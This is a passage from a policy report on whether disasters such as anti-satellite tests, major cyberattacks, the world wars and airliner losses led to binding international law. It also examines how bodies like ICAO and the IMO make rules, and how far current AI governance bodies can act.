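- In November 2021 Russia destroyed its own satellite Cosmos 1408 with a missile, leaving 1,562 pieces. The crew of the International Space Station took shelter in their capsules.

The explosions of two Chinese rocket stages, in 2022 and 2024, may also belong among these cases. FODNews' *Chinese Zhuque-2E Upper Stage Breaks Apart in Orbit* reports more than 1,000 fragments from each. But FODNews' *Chinese Long March 6A Upper Stage Breaks Apart in LEO* cites a NASA count of at least 533 for the first, and the *List* gives 700 to 900 or more for the second. No international agreement has followed either explosion, so including them would add two more failures.

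Space treaties do not prohibit destroying a satellite with a conventional missile. The 1963 test ban covers nuclear explosions in space, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nuclear weapons from orbit. The 1967 treaty also requires countries to consult before an activity that might harmfully interfere with others' use of space, but neither China nor Russia did so before its test.

The UN's main response has been a set of seven voluntary guidelines on space debris, which its committee on outer space approved in June 2007. They advise operators to avoid deliberate destruction, use up leftover fuel that might explode, and remove satellites from busy orbits when their working lives end. China's destruction of Fengyun-1C that January did not prompt the guidelines, because the text was already nearly finished. China belonged to the committee, which works by consensus, and carried out the test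 while the guidance against such acts was awaiting approval.

In 2010, after the Chinese test and the 2009 collision had made debris a more urgent subject, the committee began work on broader guidelines for the long-term sustainability of space activities. States agreed on twelve guidelines in 2016 and adopted all 21 in June 2019. They cover matters such as sharing orbital data, checking for possible collisions and supervising private operators. The final set came just over ten years after the collision, but the first twelve fall within the window for both events. The guidelines are only loosely linked to either event, so counting them as a result of one is generous.

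Russia's destruction of the satellite Cosmos 1408 drew a more direct response. In April 2022 the United States, citing the Russian test, promised not to conduct destructive missile tests against satellites, and by the end of 2023 36 other countries had made the same promise. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to do so, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against and India abstained. Those three countries and the United States have each destroyed a satellite with a missile, and of the four only the United States has made the pledge.

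The American promise covers missiles launched from the ground, sea or air, but not weapons already in orbit. The United States no longer needed the tests it gave up. China and Russia have proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space, but it would not ban ground-launched missiles like those they have tested. Each side has mainly offered to restrict what worries it about the other. A UN working group on preventing an arms race in space is due to continue until 2028.

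In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, fell on northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. A 1972 convention already made the launching state liable for damage on the ground, whether or not it was at fault. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. The agreement settled a past claim. In 1992 the UN adopted non-binding principles on nuclear power in space.

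### Five cyberattacks

Nobody keeps a reliable ranking of cyberattacks by harm, partly because victims hide their losses. The five used here are among the best known, which should make them more likely than average to have led to binding international agreements.

In April and May 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, floods of internet traffic blocked the websites of its banks, newspapers and ministries. Its largest bank reportedly lost about $1 million. Estonia blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and refused to help investigators. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, damaged about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Journalists and researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither country has acknowledged it.

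WannaCry disabled computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. England's health service cancelled about 19,000 appointments, at an estimated cost of £92 million. Estimates of worldwide damage range from $4 billion to $8 billion. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. NotPetya followed in June, spreading from Ukraine to companies such as the shipping line Maersk, which lost up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion and blamed the Russian military.

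The SolarWinds hack, discovered in December 2020, was espionage. The hackers gained access to nine American federal agencies and about 100 companies, and the United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. One estimate put insured losses at $90 million, but nobody can reliably price the stolen information.

### Voluntary norms and who wants a treaty

Governments had agreed on voluntary norms before three of these attacks. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, wrote eleven norms for peacetime. Under the norms, for example, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let attackers operate from their territory, and they should help a country under attack if it asks. The General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms.

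The 2015 norms came after the cyberattacks on Estonia and Iran, but the experts' report does not mention either attack. The report needed the consent of experts from Russia and the United States, whose governments had faced accusations over the attacks. The talks also originated before the attacks, as Russia had put the subject on the UN's agenda in 1998.

The next group of experts failed to agree in June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry and days before NotPetya. Its members could not settle how the law on self-defence and retaliation applies to cyberattacks. Neither attack led to a stronger text. In July 2025 states agreed to replace the UN's temporary working groups with a permanent one, but it decides by consensus and builds on the voluntary norms.

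Russia, which Western governments blame for three of the five attacks, has called for a binding treaty on state conduct in cyberspace. The United States and its allies have resisted. They argue that existing international law already applies, that nobody could verify a ban on hidden software, and that Russia's proposals would let governments treat foreign news and political dissent as attacks. Russia says the United States wants to avoid limits on its own cyber operations, and Stuxnet lends some support to that claim.

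Proving who carried out a cyberattack also takes time. The United States took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry and almost eight to blame Russia for NotPetya, and it kept much of its evidence secret. After Chernobyl, by contrast, fallout over Sweden pointed to a Soviet reactor within a day. By the time a government names the attacker, much of the public pressure has gone, and the accused can still deny responsibility.

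The European Union did produce binding law. Its governments condemned WannaCry and NotPetya in April 2018, and in May 2019 they adopted a regulation that lets them freeze the assets of people and organisations behind cyberattacks. They first used it in July 2020, against targets that included a Russian military intelligence unit and a North Korean company.

### Why the two cybercrime treaties do not count

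The Council of Europe opened the Budapest Convention for signature in November 2001, more than five years before the cyberattacks on Estonia. Experts had begun drafting it in 1997 because police could not easily pursue computer crime across borders. It targets offenders rather than governments, requiring parties to criminalize acts such as hacking and computer fraud and to help one another collect electronic evidence.

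The UN Convention against Cybercrime came after the major cyberattacks, but it began as Russia's alternative to the Budapest Convention. Russia objected to a Budapest clause that lets investigators obtain some data stored in another country without asking its government, if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data consents. In December 2019 the General Assembly backed Russia's proposal for negotiations by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Most Western states opposed it, then joined the talks to limit what the treaty would require.

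The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. It requires states to criminalise a list of computer offences and to share electronic evidence of serious crimes. Human rights groups and technology companies warned that governments could use it to pursue critics abroad. More than 70 states signed when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, though the United States did not. The treaty needs 40 ratifications and is not yet in force. Once in force, it will still not prohibit a government from carrying out an attack like NotPetya.

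### When a culprit can accept a new rule

A treaty can follow a catastrophe even when a powerful state was responsible. The Soviet Union was responsible for both KAL 007 and Chernobyl, and it voted for the law that followed each. Both texts applied equally to all states, made no finding about the past and gave the Soviet government something it could use. By contrast, the proposed MH17 tribunal would have judged the actions of Russia's forces, and a ban on anti-satellite tests would take away a weapon that several governments want to keep.

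The later shootdowns may also have produced little law because Article 3 bis already contained the main rule, just as the notification convention already did when the Fukushima accident happened. ICAO adopted new binding standards on flight tracking after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 vanished in March 2014. Nobody had shown that a government was responsible for that loss. But tracking aircraft is also cheaper and less sensitive than closing a country's airspace, so comparing MH370 with the shootdowns does not show how much a government's responsibility for a disaster affects whether new rules follow.

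### Outcome classes

Events in italics are outside the severity lists.

| Event | State blamed | Scale of harm | Worldwide outcome | Main texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libyan Arab 114, 1973 | Israel | 108 deaths | No specific result | None |
| KAL 007, 1983 | Soviet Union | 269 deaths | Binding amendment | Article 3 bis, 1984 |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | United States | 290 deaths | Soft law only | ICAO manual, 1990 |
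| MH17, 2014 | Russia | 298 deaths | Soft law only | ICAO conflict-zone manual, 2018 |
| PS752, 2020 | Iran | 176 deaths | Soft law only so far | Revised ICAO manual, 2023 |
| Fengyun-1C, 2007 | China | 3,549 fragments | Soft law only | Sustainability guidelines, first set 2016 |
| Iridium–Cosmos, 2009 | None clearly | At least 1,716 fragments | Soft law only | Sustainability guidelines, first set 2016 |
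| Cosmos 1408, 2021 | Russia | 1,562 fragments | Soft law only so far | General Assembly resolution, 2022 |
| Estonia, 2007 | Russia | About $1 million at one bank | No specific result | None |
| Stuxnet, 2010 | United States and Israel | About 1,000 centrifuges | No specific result | None |
| WannaCry, 2017 | North Korea | $4–8 billion | No specific result so far; binding regulation in the European Union | EU sanctions regulation, 2019 |
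| NotPetya, 2017 | Russia | Over $10 billion | No specific result so far; binding regulation in the European Union | EU sanctions regulation, 2019 |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Russia | Nine federal agencies, about 100 companies | No specific result so far | None |
| *Lockerbie, 1988* | Libya | 270 deaths | New treaty in force | Plastic explosives convention, 1991 |
| *Cosmos 954, 1978* | Soviet Union | Radioactive debris in Canada | No specific result within ten years | (UN principles, 1992) |

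One of the five shootdowns led to worldwide binding law, and none of the three satellite break-ups or five cyberattacks did. The MH17 classification is the least certain because ICAO also sets standards in annexes to the Chicago Convention, and these bind members that do not formally opt out. If ICAO documents show that MH17 was a reason for changing one of these standards by July 2024, the shootdown would move up to the binding-amendment class. Similar evidence that the Estonia attack or Stuxnet was a reason for the 2015 norms would only move that attack from the lowest class to soft law.

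## World wars and the law that followed them

The winners of the two world wars wrote more binding law than states have produced after any other catastrophe. The losing governments could not refuse the new rules, unlike most governments accused of shootdowns, satellite tests and cyberattacks.

| Agreement | Adopted | In force | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations Covenant | June 1919 | January 1920 | A permanent body whose members promised to protect one another from aggression |
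| Constitution of the International Labour Organization | June 1919 | January 1920 | Employers and workers vote on draft treaties alongside governments |
| Geneva Protocol | June 1925 | February 1928 | A ban on germ warfare, alongside one on gas |
| Bretton Woods agreements | July 1944 | December 1945 | The IMF, the World Bank and managed exchange rates |
| United Nations Charter | June 1945 | October 1945 | A general ban on force, and a council whose decisions bind all members |
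| Genocide Convention | December 1948 | January 1951 | Genocide is a crime in peacetime as well as in war |
| Four Geneva Conventions | August 1949 | October 1950 | A full convention on civilians in enemy hands, and minimum rules for civil wars |

### After 1918

The Covenant of the League of Nations was the first part of the Treaty of Versailles. Under Article 10, members undertook to preserve one another's territory against "external aggression" (League of Nations, 1919). Earlier conferences between states had met only occasionally, but the League had a permanent staff of about 700, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025).

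The peace treaties also created the International Labour Organization (ILO), which much later adopted the convention on industrial accidents that followed the Bhopal disaster. 1914-1918-online's *International Labour Organization* (2020) traces the ILO to an association of reformers that had secured two treaties in 1906, one against white phosphorus in matches and one against night work for women. By 1919 governments also feared revolution. Attempts to set up soviet republics in Hungary and Bavaria hurried the drafting commission, which finished in under two months. The ILO adopted 67 conventions by 1939 and continued after the League of Nations dissolved.

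The rule on poison gas took longer. Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make or import gas but placed no such limit on the victors. In 1920 the League's military advisers opposed going further, arguing that gas was no crueller than certain other methods if armies used it only against soldiers. Public opinion was more hostile to gas, and at a conference in Washington in 1922 the American delegate Elihu Root cited Article 171 in proposing a general ban on its use. Five powers signed the treaty, but it never took effect because France objected to its clauses on submarines and refused to ratify it.

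In 1925 the United States tried again at a League conference on the arms trade, proposing a ban on exports of poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that they would have no gas while the producers kept theirs. The delegates instead adopted a protocol against using gas in war. It reused much of Root's wording and, at Poland's request, also covered germ warfare. Zanders reports that the protocol is barely a page long and had 146 parties by April 2025. But it let states keep making and storing gas, and many reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

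### After 1945

Delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944 and agreed to create the IMF and what became the World Bank. These agreements were treaties, unlike the banking standards that followed later crises. Members would keep their currencies within 1% of a fixed rate against the dollar, and the United States would exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. The IMF would lend to countries that ran short of foreign currency. Ghizoni explains in *Creation of the Bretton Woods System* that the delegates wanted to avoid repeating the competitive devaluations and trade barriers of the Great Depression, so the agreements were a response to the Depression as well as the war.

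The UN Charter bans states from threatening or using force against each other, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. The Council can issue orders that bind every member, but the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China can each veto them.

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish lawyer, coined the word "genocide" in 1944, and four years later the UN General Assembly adopted a convention against it. The judges at Nuremberg had punished the persecution of civilians only when it was connected to the war. The Genocide Convention removed that limit and requires states to prevent and punish acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. It omits political groups, partly because the Soviet Union opposed including them.

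The Red Cross had drafted a convention on civilians by 1934, and the Swiss government planned a conference on it for 1940, but war broke out first. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 gave civilians under enemy control detailed protection. They did little to restrict the bombing of cities, which the victors had carried out on a huge scale. States did not agree on detailed rules for such bombing until 1977.

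### Why the winners could write so much law

In May 1919 the German delegation sent the Allies its own 66-article plan for a league, which they declined to discuss. According to the notes in the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, Germany accepted obligations to the other parties under the Covenant when it ratified the peace treaty, but they owed it none in return until it joined the League in 1926. The defeated had even less say in 1945, when only states that had declared war on Germany and Japan by that March were invited to the San Francisco conference that finished the UN Charter.

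Much of the drafting took place during the fighting. The United Nations' *Preparatory Years* dates the first American planning committee to December 1939, nearly two years before the United States entered the war. In August 1941 President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, referred in the Atlantic Charter to a future "permanent system of general security". American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials wrote the working text at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, between August and October 1944. The American, British and Soviet leaders settled the Council's voting rules at Yalta in February 1945, and the San Francisco conference took only two months. Preparation for Bretton Woods also began more than two years before the delegates arrived.

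Unlike an explosion or a shipwreck, a long war gives governments time to agree on a treaty text while the danger is still present and to adopt it before their alliance breaks up. The old institutions also had few defenders by 1945, because governments had abandoned the gold standard and the League of Nations had failed to prevent the war.

### Ikenberry's explanation and its rivals

In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) argues that winning a great war gives a state a "windfall" of power. The state can then dominate weaker states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary lead into a lasting order. Weaker states fear domination and abandonment, and the winner can reassure them by working through institutions that limit its own freedom of action. In return, they commit themselves to rules that will still suit the winner when its lead has shrunk.

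Ikenberry expects such a bargain to be more likely when the winner's lead is large, because the winner has more to offer and the others have more to fear. He also expects democracies to be better at it, since their allies can follow their debates and try to influence them. Britain tried something similar in 1815, but its autocratic partners could not make reliable promises. After 1945 the United States had a larger lead than Britain's, and its main partners were democracies. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was achievable in 1919 and failed largely because of President Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and the clumsy use of American power. He may be right, but with only three cases, this explanation makes his theory hard to test.

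Robert Gilpin, another political scientist, offers a simpler explanation, which Ikenberry summarises. War reveals which state is strongest, that state writes rules to suit itself, and the rules last until power shifts again. On this view, the winner's self-restraint doesn't explain much. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, also doubts that institutions can effectively limit a dominant state. Bretton Woods partly supports him, because President Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971 when keeping it had become too costly for the United States. But the IMF survived, as Ikenberry would expect. Other scholars credit fear of the Soviet Union with holding the Western allies together. This explains NATO well but not the Charter or Bretton Woods, since Soviet officials helped to negotiate both.

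Ikenberry and Gilpin both explain the postwar agreements by the distribution of power after the fighting, not by the number of people killed. Their explanations fit the Genocide and Geneva Conventions less well. States adopted these conventions after the wartime alliance had broken down, and the United States did not ratify the Genocide Convention until 1988. Public horror at what had happened and the earlier work of Lemkin and the Red Cross probably mattered more.

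### What victory could not deliver

Wilson helped set the terms in Paris, but he needed two thirds of the US Senate to approve them. Many Republicans thought the League took away too much American sovereignty, and Wilson rejected the reservations that Senator Henry Cabot Lodge proposed. Annenberg Classroom gives the votes as 38 to 53 in 1919 and 49 to 35 in 1920, the second seven short of the required majority. The United States never joined the League. It also ignored a 1919 arms trade convention, which 28 states had signed and which never took effect.

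The League operated for two decades but could not restrain a determined great power. In February 1933 its Assembly found against Japan over the seizure of Manchuria, and a month later Japan gave notice that it would leave. Germany did the same in October. League members imposed sanctions on Italy after it invaded Ethiopia in 1935, but lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had taken control of the country.

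The largest failure after 1945 was the attempt to agree on controls for the atomic bomb. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to propose them. That June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining onwards. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

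The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead wanted to ban and destroy the bombs before discussing controls, and to keep the veto. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States was still armed, whereas Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check on other countries. The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Historians disagree about whether either government seriously wanted a deal.

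The victors banned some of the defeated countries from having atomic weapons. Italy's 1947 peace treaty included such a ban, much as Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany gas. But if Hiroshima and Nagasaki were counted as a separate catastrophe, no worldwide treaty on nuclear weapons would fall within their ten-year window. Even the IAEA's founding statute was adopted in October 1956, more than a year after the window closed.

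### Smaller wars

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops during the 1980–88 war, and in March 1988 its forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing several thousand people. Iraq had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1931. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris, expressed concern about the recent use of chemical weapons and urged negotiators in Geneva to finish a full ban.

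The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It bans making and storing chemical weapons as well as using them, requires states to destroy their stocks, and gives an international organisation the power to inspect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) counts 193 members, though it notes that Syria later violated the convention. The Iran–Iraq war qualifies as a preceding catastrophe under the counting rules, but diplomats had been discussing such a ban since the late 1960s. They also needed the Soviet Union to accept intrusive inspections, which it did in 1987 as the Cold War was ending.

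The wars in Yugoslavia and the 1994 genocide in Rwanda led the Security Council to set up a criminal tribunal for each. The UN's legal experts finished a draft statute for a permanent court in 1994. In July 1998 states adopted the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, by 120 votes to 7 with 21 abstentions, and it took effect four years later. The statute makes the use of gas a war crime, in wording taken from the Geneva Protocol. A coalition of mostly small and middle-sized states, rather than the victors of a war, pushed the treaty through against American opposition. The United States, Russia, China and India have all stayed out, so the court can operate but has little power over the strongest armies.

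Other wars produced less international law. The Korean War killed more than two million people and the 1971 war in Bangladesh several hundred thousand or more, and neither led to a worldwide treaty of its own. The Congo war of 1998–2003 led to a regional security pact. The Vietnam War contributed to new law, including a 1976 convention against using weather modification as a weapon. These examples cannot show what share of the deadliest wars led to binding agreements, because they were not drawn from a list of wars ranked by deaths.

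### Why the world wars stay out of the main count

The severity lists leave out the world wars because they differ from the other events in the factor that most often decides the result, which is how much power remains with the governments that would lose from a new rule. After an oil spill or a cyberattack, those governments still have their votes, vetoes and markets, but the world wars left several of them defeated or occupied. Adding two events to lists of about fifty would hardly change the overall share. Two cases are also too few to show how often even a war on that scale produces lasting law, especially since the second broke out after the first settlement had failed.

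The world wars opened the way for law on a much larger scale than other catastrophes did because they changed which governments could refuse it. Death toll alone doesn't explain the difference, since the 1918 influenza pandemic probably killed more people than the First World War and led to no treaty. The Soviet Union could still refuse a treaty in December 1946, and the Baruch Plan stalled only sixteen months after Hiroshima. No event on the severity lists left a major power unable to refuse one.

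## How standing organisations turn disasters into rules

After any disaster short of a world war, governments that dislike a new rule still have a vote, so the rule usually needs their consent or at least their silence. The member states of several standing organisations (permanent bodies with staff and a procedure for making rules) have agreed in advance that silence counts as consent. A rule adopted there can therefore bind a government that neither approves it nor objects to it.

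### From accident to rule

An accident usually becomes a binding rule in five steps, and each of them can fail:

1. Investigators work out what happened. They may never do so if a government withholds evidence, as China did over COVID-19, or investigates its own forces, as Iran did over flight PS752.
2. A member state or the organisation's staff proposes a rule. After the West African Ebola epidemic, the worst-hit countries had too little power to press for one.
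3. A committee drafts the text. The costs become clear at this stage, and governments and companies ask for exceptions or more time.
4. The members adopt it. Where they work by consensus, one determined state can stop them.
5. The rule takes effect, either because enough states ratify it or because too few object.

This process is routine at ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The Polish Civil Aviation Authority explains that most proposals go to the Air Navigation Commission, a technical body, which reviews them before and after governments and international organisations comment. ICAO's Council then adopts the text by a two-thirds vote. ICAO, which manages more than 12,000 standards and recommendations, says this typically takes about two years.

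### When silence counts as consent

Amendments to International Maritime Organization (IMO) conventions used to take effect only if a large share of the parties, usually two thirds, accepted them. An amendment could therefore fail because governments did nothing, even if none opposed it. States adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the convention on safety at sea, six times between 1966 and 1973, and IMO's *Conventions* reports that none of the six took effect.

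The 1974 version of SOLAS introduced tacit acceptance. Amendments to most of its technical rules now take effect unless more than one third of the parties object, or parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. Parties normally have two years to object, but the IMO's safety committee can shorten this to one. A state that objects does not have to follow the new rule, even if the amendment takes effect.

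Suppose a convention has 150 parties. Sixty accept an amendment, ten with small fleets object, and eighty never reply. Under a two-thirds rule, the amendment fails because it needs 100 acceptances. Under tacit acceptance, 51 parties would have to object to stop it, so it passes and binds the 140 parties that did not object.

The IMO's power to impose binding rules comes from SOLAS and similar conventions. Its founding convention, printed in the UK Treaty Series (1982), lets its Assembly recommend safety rules and convene conferences to write treaties, but not impose rules on members.

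ICAO's power comes from its founding treaty, *The Chicago Convention* (1944). Article 37 requires the organisation to adopt standards on subjects such as airworthiness, air traffic control and accident investigation. A majority of all member states can block a new standard. A single state can opt out without permission under Article 38, but it must tell ICAO how its own practice differs. After an amendment, it has sixty days to do so.

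| Body | What it can adopt | When a state is bound | How a state stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO | Amendments to the technical parts of SOLAS and similar conventions | On a set date, if it belongs to the convention | Objects in time |
| ICAO | Standards in annexes to the Chicago Convention | Once the standard takes effect | Notifies ICAO of a difference |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Regulations on a few listed subjects, including the spread of disease | After a notice period | Rejects them or enters a reservation in time |
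| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Draft treaties and safety standards | When it consents to a treaty | Does nothing |
| Basel Committee | Banking standards, by consensus | Never under international law | Does not copy them into national rules |
| UN space committee | Guidelines and draft treaties, by consensus | When it joins a resulting treaty | Does nothing |

The IAEA's safety standards are binding only for its own projects and those it assists, unless a state asks to apply them more widely. Governments probably accept the stronger powers of the first three bodies because opting out is so easy.

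### MH370 and the flight-tracking standards

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. Its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to air traffic control, stopped transmitting less than an hour after take-off. The first search lasted almost three years and did not find the main wreckage.

Air France flight 447 crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, and searchers took two years to recover its flight recorders. An ICAO spokesman quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Ten years on, questions remain over* said that the tracking rules appeared to come quickly after MH370 only because they built on work begun after the Air France crash.

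In May 2014 airlines and ICAO agreed to expand tracking voluntarily before making it compulsory (AIN's *Industry Agrees To Introduce Mandatory Aircraft Tracking*, 2014). A task force coordinated by the airlines' association, IATA, found that airlines could track flights over remote areas with existing reporting methods (Aviation Week's *IATA welcomes ICAO tracking standard recommendation*). An ICAO conference then recommended that aircraft report their position every fifteen minutes. The original deadline was November 2016, but an advisory group asked for two more years so that airlines could prepare (50 Sky Shades' *ICAO Urges Delay In Compulsory Airliner Tracking*, 2015).

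The Council adopted the standard in November 2015, twenty months after the loss. It would take legal effect in March 2016, and airlines had to comply by 8 November 2018 (AIN, *ICAO Adopts 15-min. Interval Position Reporting*, 2015). Under the text in ICAO's *Global SAR Update* (2020), an airline must automatically track its aircraft at least every fifteen minutes over the ocean if air traffic controllers receive positions less often than that. The duty covers aircraft with a maximum take-off weight above 45.5 tonnes and more than 19 seats. For aircraft above 27 tonnes, the same interval is recommended, including over land. A government can allow longer gaps if the airline shows that it can manage the risk.

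A jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 225 kilometres in fifteen minutes. If it reports its position every fifteen minutes and one report fails to arrive, it could have come down anywhere in a circle of about 160,000 square kilometres. With a report every minute, the circle shrinks to about 700 square kilometres.

In March 2016 the Council therefore adopted a second standard, for aircraft in distress. At least once a minute, new aircraft above 27 tonnes would have to send information that the airline could use to work out their position. Aviation Today (2018) adds that the equipment must not depend on the aircraft's power supply, and nobody on board should be able to disconnect it. The Council also extended cockpit voice recordings from two hours to 25, according to the South China Morning Post.

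ICAO's members could agree on both standards without knowing why MH370 had disappeared. The standards were already more than two years old when Malaysia's investigators reported in 2018 that they could not determine the cause. Adopting a rule for finding lost aircraft did not require blaming anyone, and airlines could meet the first part of it with equipment many of them already had.

The distress standard has gone less smoothly. It was due to apply from January 2021, but ICAO consulted governments and found that the industry was not ready (Aviation Week's *ICAO Postpones Distress Tracking Mandate*). The Council moved the date to 2023. In July 2022 it changed the rule again, so that aircraft receiving their first airworthiness certificate from January 2024 had to have the equipment by January 2025 (ICAO's *ADS Guidance*). Each new date required another formal amendment, an inconvenience the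 United States pointed out to ICAO's Assembly in *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation*.

Some manufacturers missed that deadline too. ICAO's *Electronic Bulletin* attributed this to delays in certifying the equipment and noted that some countries were granting exemptions. The Dominican Republic complained in *Technical Limitations for the Implementation of the Global Aeronautical Distress and Safety* (2025) that countries which had promptly copied the standard into national law now had to process a large number of exemption requests, and it asked ICAO for a transition period. The European Union's own version has been in force since January 2025, but Transport Malta's *Autonomous Distress Tracking (ADT)* (2026) reports a coordinated set of exemptions there as well.

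The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told foreign airlines in *Global Aeronautical Distress Safety System (GADSS)* (May 2026) that it had filed a difference under Article 38, because it considers an existing system, ADS-B Out, equivalent. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, normally through the transponder. A crew can switch the transponder off, so the system probably would not have helped with MH370.

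Even a state that files no difference has to write the standard into its own rules before enforcing it against airlines. Aviation Today found that China, Malaysia, Singapore and European regulators had done this for fifteen-minute tracking by November 2018, but that the American regulator had published no guidance on it. Two years later, an IATA survey found no country with specific rules on distress tracking, according to Aviation Today (2020).

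Australia's transport safety bureau, which led the underwater search for MH370, considers the problem only partly solved. It warns in *Aircraft tracking* that reports every fifteen minutes may not narrow a search enough to find survivors in time, and that the one-minute rule will have limited effect for decades because it does not cover existing aircraft. Some airlines have gone further than either standard requires.

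Under the counting rules, the loss of MH370 qualifies as having led to a binding amendment, but it does not add to the count because it isn't on a severity list.

### Whether the body matters more than the disaster

The Option Space, a newsletter that covers AI governance, argues that the Chernobyl conventions would have taken far longer without the IAEA. The Soviet Union might have refused to attend a conference called by Western governments, and those governments might not have trusted one called by Moscow, but both sides already belonged to the agency. Other bodies were poor alternatives because vetoes could paralyse the Security Council, the General Assembly had little nuclear expertise, and the OECD did not include the Soviet Union. By contrast, Chatham House says the WannaCry cyberattack led to little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

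The severity lists only weakly support the bolder claim that binding results are more common where an organisation can make rules by default. Shipping, health and aviation have such organisations, and five of the 25 tanker spills, outbreaks and shootdowns on the lists led to worldwide binding law. In the other fields, three of 28 events did. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. Only three of the five events, the *Amoco Cadiz*, SARS and COVID-19, led to rules made by default. The texts adopted after the *Torrey Canyon* and KAL 007 needed ratification.

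The default makes a much clearer difference once states have agreed on a text. SOLAS is the best comparison, because the organisation and the subject stayed the same while the procedure changed. None of the amendments of 1966–73 took effect under the old rule, whereas the IMO says amendments now generally do so within 18 to 24 months. ICAO's procedures also differ in speed. Its ban on shooting at airliners, adopted as an amendment to the Chicago Convention itself, took fourteen years to enter into force, while its first flight-tracking standard took legal effect four months after adoption.

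But after almost every event on the lists that produced no binding law, states adopted only voluntary guidance or nothing at all. They had nothing to ratify, so changing the rule on ratification would not have helped.

Governments create strong organisations where they already want common rules, so their willingness to cooperate could explain both the organisations and the resulting law. An airline cannot refit its aircraft at every border, and a shipowner wants one set of standards for every port, so states had good reasons to give ICAO and the IMO's conventions unusual powers. They have never given any organisation similar powers over nuclear weapons or cyberattacks. The SOLAS comparison is partial evidence against this explanation, since the members' interests probably changed less between the 1960s and 1980s than the procedure did. But it does not show that a new organisation would produce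 rules in a field where governments disagree.

The same organisation can respond to similar events in different ways. WHO's members could have used their opt-out procedure after the Ebola epidemic of 2014, as they had after SARS, but they chose voluntary plans. The UN space committee drafted five treaties in the 1960s and 1970s and has drafted none since, although it still works by consensus. Fukushima is a weaker counterexample because the IAEA has no opt-out procedure. Such a procedure would have answered the complaint that Switzerland's proposed amendment would be slow to ratify, but not the objection to the cost of refitting old reactors.

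Rules that take effect unless states object are also narrower than treaties. They have to fit within an existing convention, and states rarely let an organisation impose large costs this way. The amendment that followed the *Amoco Cadiz* spill dealt with steering gear. After COVID-19, WHO's members left the expensive deal over vaccines to a separate treaty. One exception is that IMO's members used tacit acceptance to force single-hulled tankers out of service, though only after American and European pressure.

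A standing organisation probably helps most when governments already want a rule but would otherwise be slow to approve it. There is much less evidence that it can make reluctant governments willing.

### What the AI bodies may do

No international AI body can make rules by default. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 over American opposition. They summarise evidence about AI's risks and benefits in a yearly report that must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They have no power to enter a company's premises, demand its records or propose binding rules.

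The Dialogue lets governments discuss the panel's findings and compare policies. The Assembly scheduled the first sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarise the discussion, but the Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI.

The network of national AI institutes is more technical. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in November 2024, and a year later it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founder. Members compare methods and test models together. The network is not based on a treaty and cannot bind its members or any company. Some institutes can examine unreleased models, but generally under agreements with the developers.

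Chatham House suggests giving the institutes formal duties in a crisis and using their network to host teams of experts who could respond quickly to an AI incident. It also recommends drafting agreements in advance and writing procedures for cross-border incidents that the UN's technology office could use without waiting for a treaty. Most of these proposals would strengthen investigation and the drafting of rules. Governments would still have to choose a forum for negotiations, adopt a text and ratify it.

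ICAO and the IMO could use their existing procedures to make rules on AI in aircraft or ships that bind states, but they have no power over how a company trains or releases a general-purpose model.

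## Treaties that stayed thin, unratified or never took effect

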